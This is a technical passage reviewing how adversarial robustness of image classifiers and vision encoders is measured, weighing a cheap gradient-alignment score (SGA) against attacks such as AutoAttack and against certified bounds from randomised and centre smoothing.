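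In the LLaVA group, the reference attack was probably too weak. It left the undefended encoder with 57.6% accuracy at 8/255, on questions that every model had answered correctly before the attack. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a LLaVA model that had the same type of encoder at only 4/255, its average score over four tasks fell to 1.0. The tasks and scoring differ, but not enough to plausibly explain such a large gap if both attacks were thorough. Reference rankings may also change again as attacks improve. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gradient attack that does more damage than the previous best ones.

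The experiments also provide little evidence about masked gradients. Every model tested was either undefended or adversarially trained, and adversarial training rarely causes severe masking. A defence that masks its gradients would also distort the gradient that SGA uses.

SGA does better than other scores that need little compute. The strongest of those overall, which divides the model's lead for its chosen class by the length of the gradient, averaged 74.3%. One-step FGSM averaged only 47.8%, but the comparison was unfair. With ten images, its accuracy can take only 11 values, so models often tie, and the agreement measure counts each tie as an error. A one-step attack on a thousand images might rank models much better.

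The link with edges seems real, because average agreement fell from 83.7% to 62.1% when Wang and colleagues shuffled the gradient's pixels. In the L2 group with face photographs, though, agreement was still 88.8% after shuffling, so much of it did not depend on the gradient following the picture.

An SGA score also isn't an accuracy, so a score of 0.4 doesn't correspond to any share of images. Wang and colleagues make no claims about comparisons between groups of models, and without calibration, adding a model to a group can change the settings and thus every other model's score. They offer SGA as a first stage before attacks or formal guarantees, and state that its scores do not guarantee security. Even for that first stage, a quick attack has an advantage, because an adversarial example proves a weakness that a low SGA score only suggests.

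### Can a model learn to score well without being robust?

*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) describes an attempt to make a classifier robust by training it to have gradients that look like pictures. A second network is trained to distinguish the classifier's processed gradients from natural images, and the classifier is trained to fool it.

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network by Chan and colleagues to 0.26%. The network was probably trained with this method. If so, training for image-like gradients gave almost no robustness at that radius. Nobody has published an SGA score for the network, so it is a reason for doubt but not yet a counterexample.

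Wang and colleagues reply that an attacker controls neither the test images nor the scoring, so raising the score requires changing how the model responds to its input. They cite work linking gradient alignment to robustness and argue that changes that raise the score may also make the model more robust. This reply works better against an outsider who wants to tamper with the test than against a developer who trains for a high score. The developer can change the model freely, and whether changes that raise the score also make the model more robust is in dispute.

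There is also a mathematical reason to doubt SGA. It uses the gradient only at the unmodified image, and that gradient does not determine what the network does elsewhere in the ball. In the one-dimensional example above, the slope at the starting point did not reveal the error at δ = 0.64. A direct test would be to train a network on a smooth version of the SGA score, without adversarial examples, and then run AutoAttack on it. Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

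### Guarantees from below

Certified robustness comes from a proof that no change within a given radius can alter the model's answer. The share of test images with both a correct answer and such a proof is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy, and its accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies within that 0.64-point range.

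The two bounds can also show which of two models is more robust. If model A has a certified accuracy of 40% and a single gradient step lowers model B's accuracy to 30% on the same images and at the same radius, A is more robust, and no later attack can reverse the order.

Guarantees take a lot of computation, however. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used randomised smoothing, as Carmon and colleagues had. They needed 100,000 noisy copies of each image, so they certified only 200 images. With a sample that small, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote over the copies, not to the original classifier.

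The certified radii are also small. At an L2 radius of 0.935, adversarial training tripled the certified accuracy of classifiers built on MoCo v2. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, that radius covers every change of up to about 0.6/255 per pixel value, far below the 8/255 that most attacks on CIFAR-10 use. At large radii, certified methods as of 2020 could not match the accuracy that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks kept under attack.

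Certified accuracy still requires labels. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also used centre smoothing, a label-free relative of randomised smoothing that bounds how widely an image's embedding spreads when noise is added. Adversarial training reduced this spread for both MoCo encoders, but it also made impersonation easier for MoCo v3, so a guarantee about embeddings does not necessarily protect the classifier that uses them.
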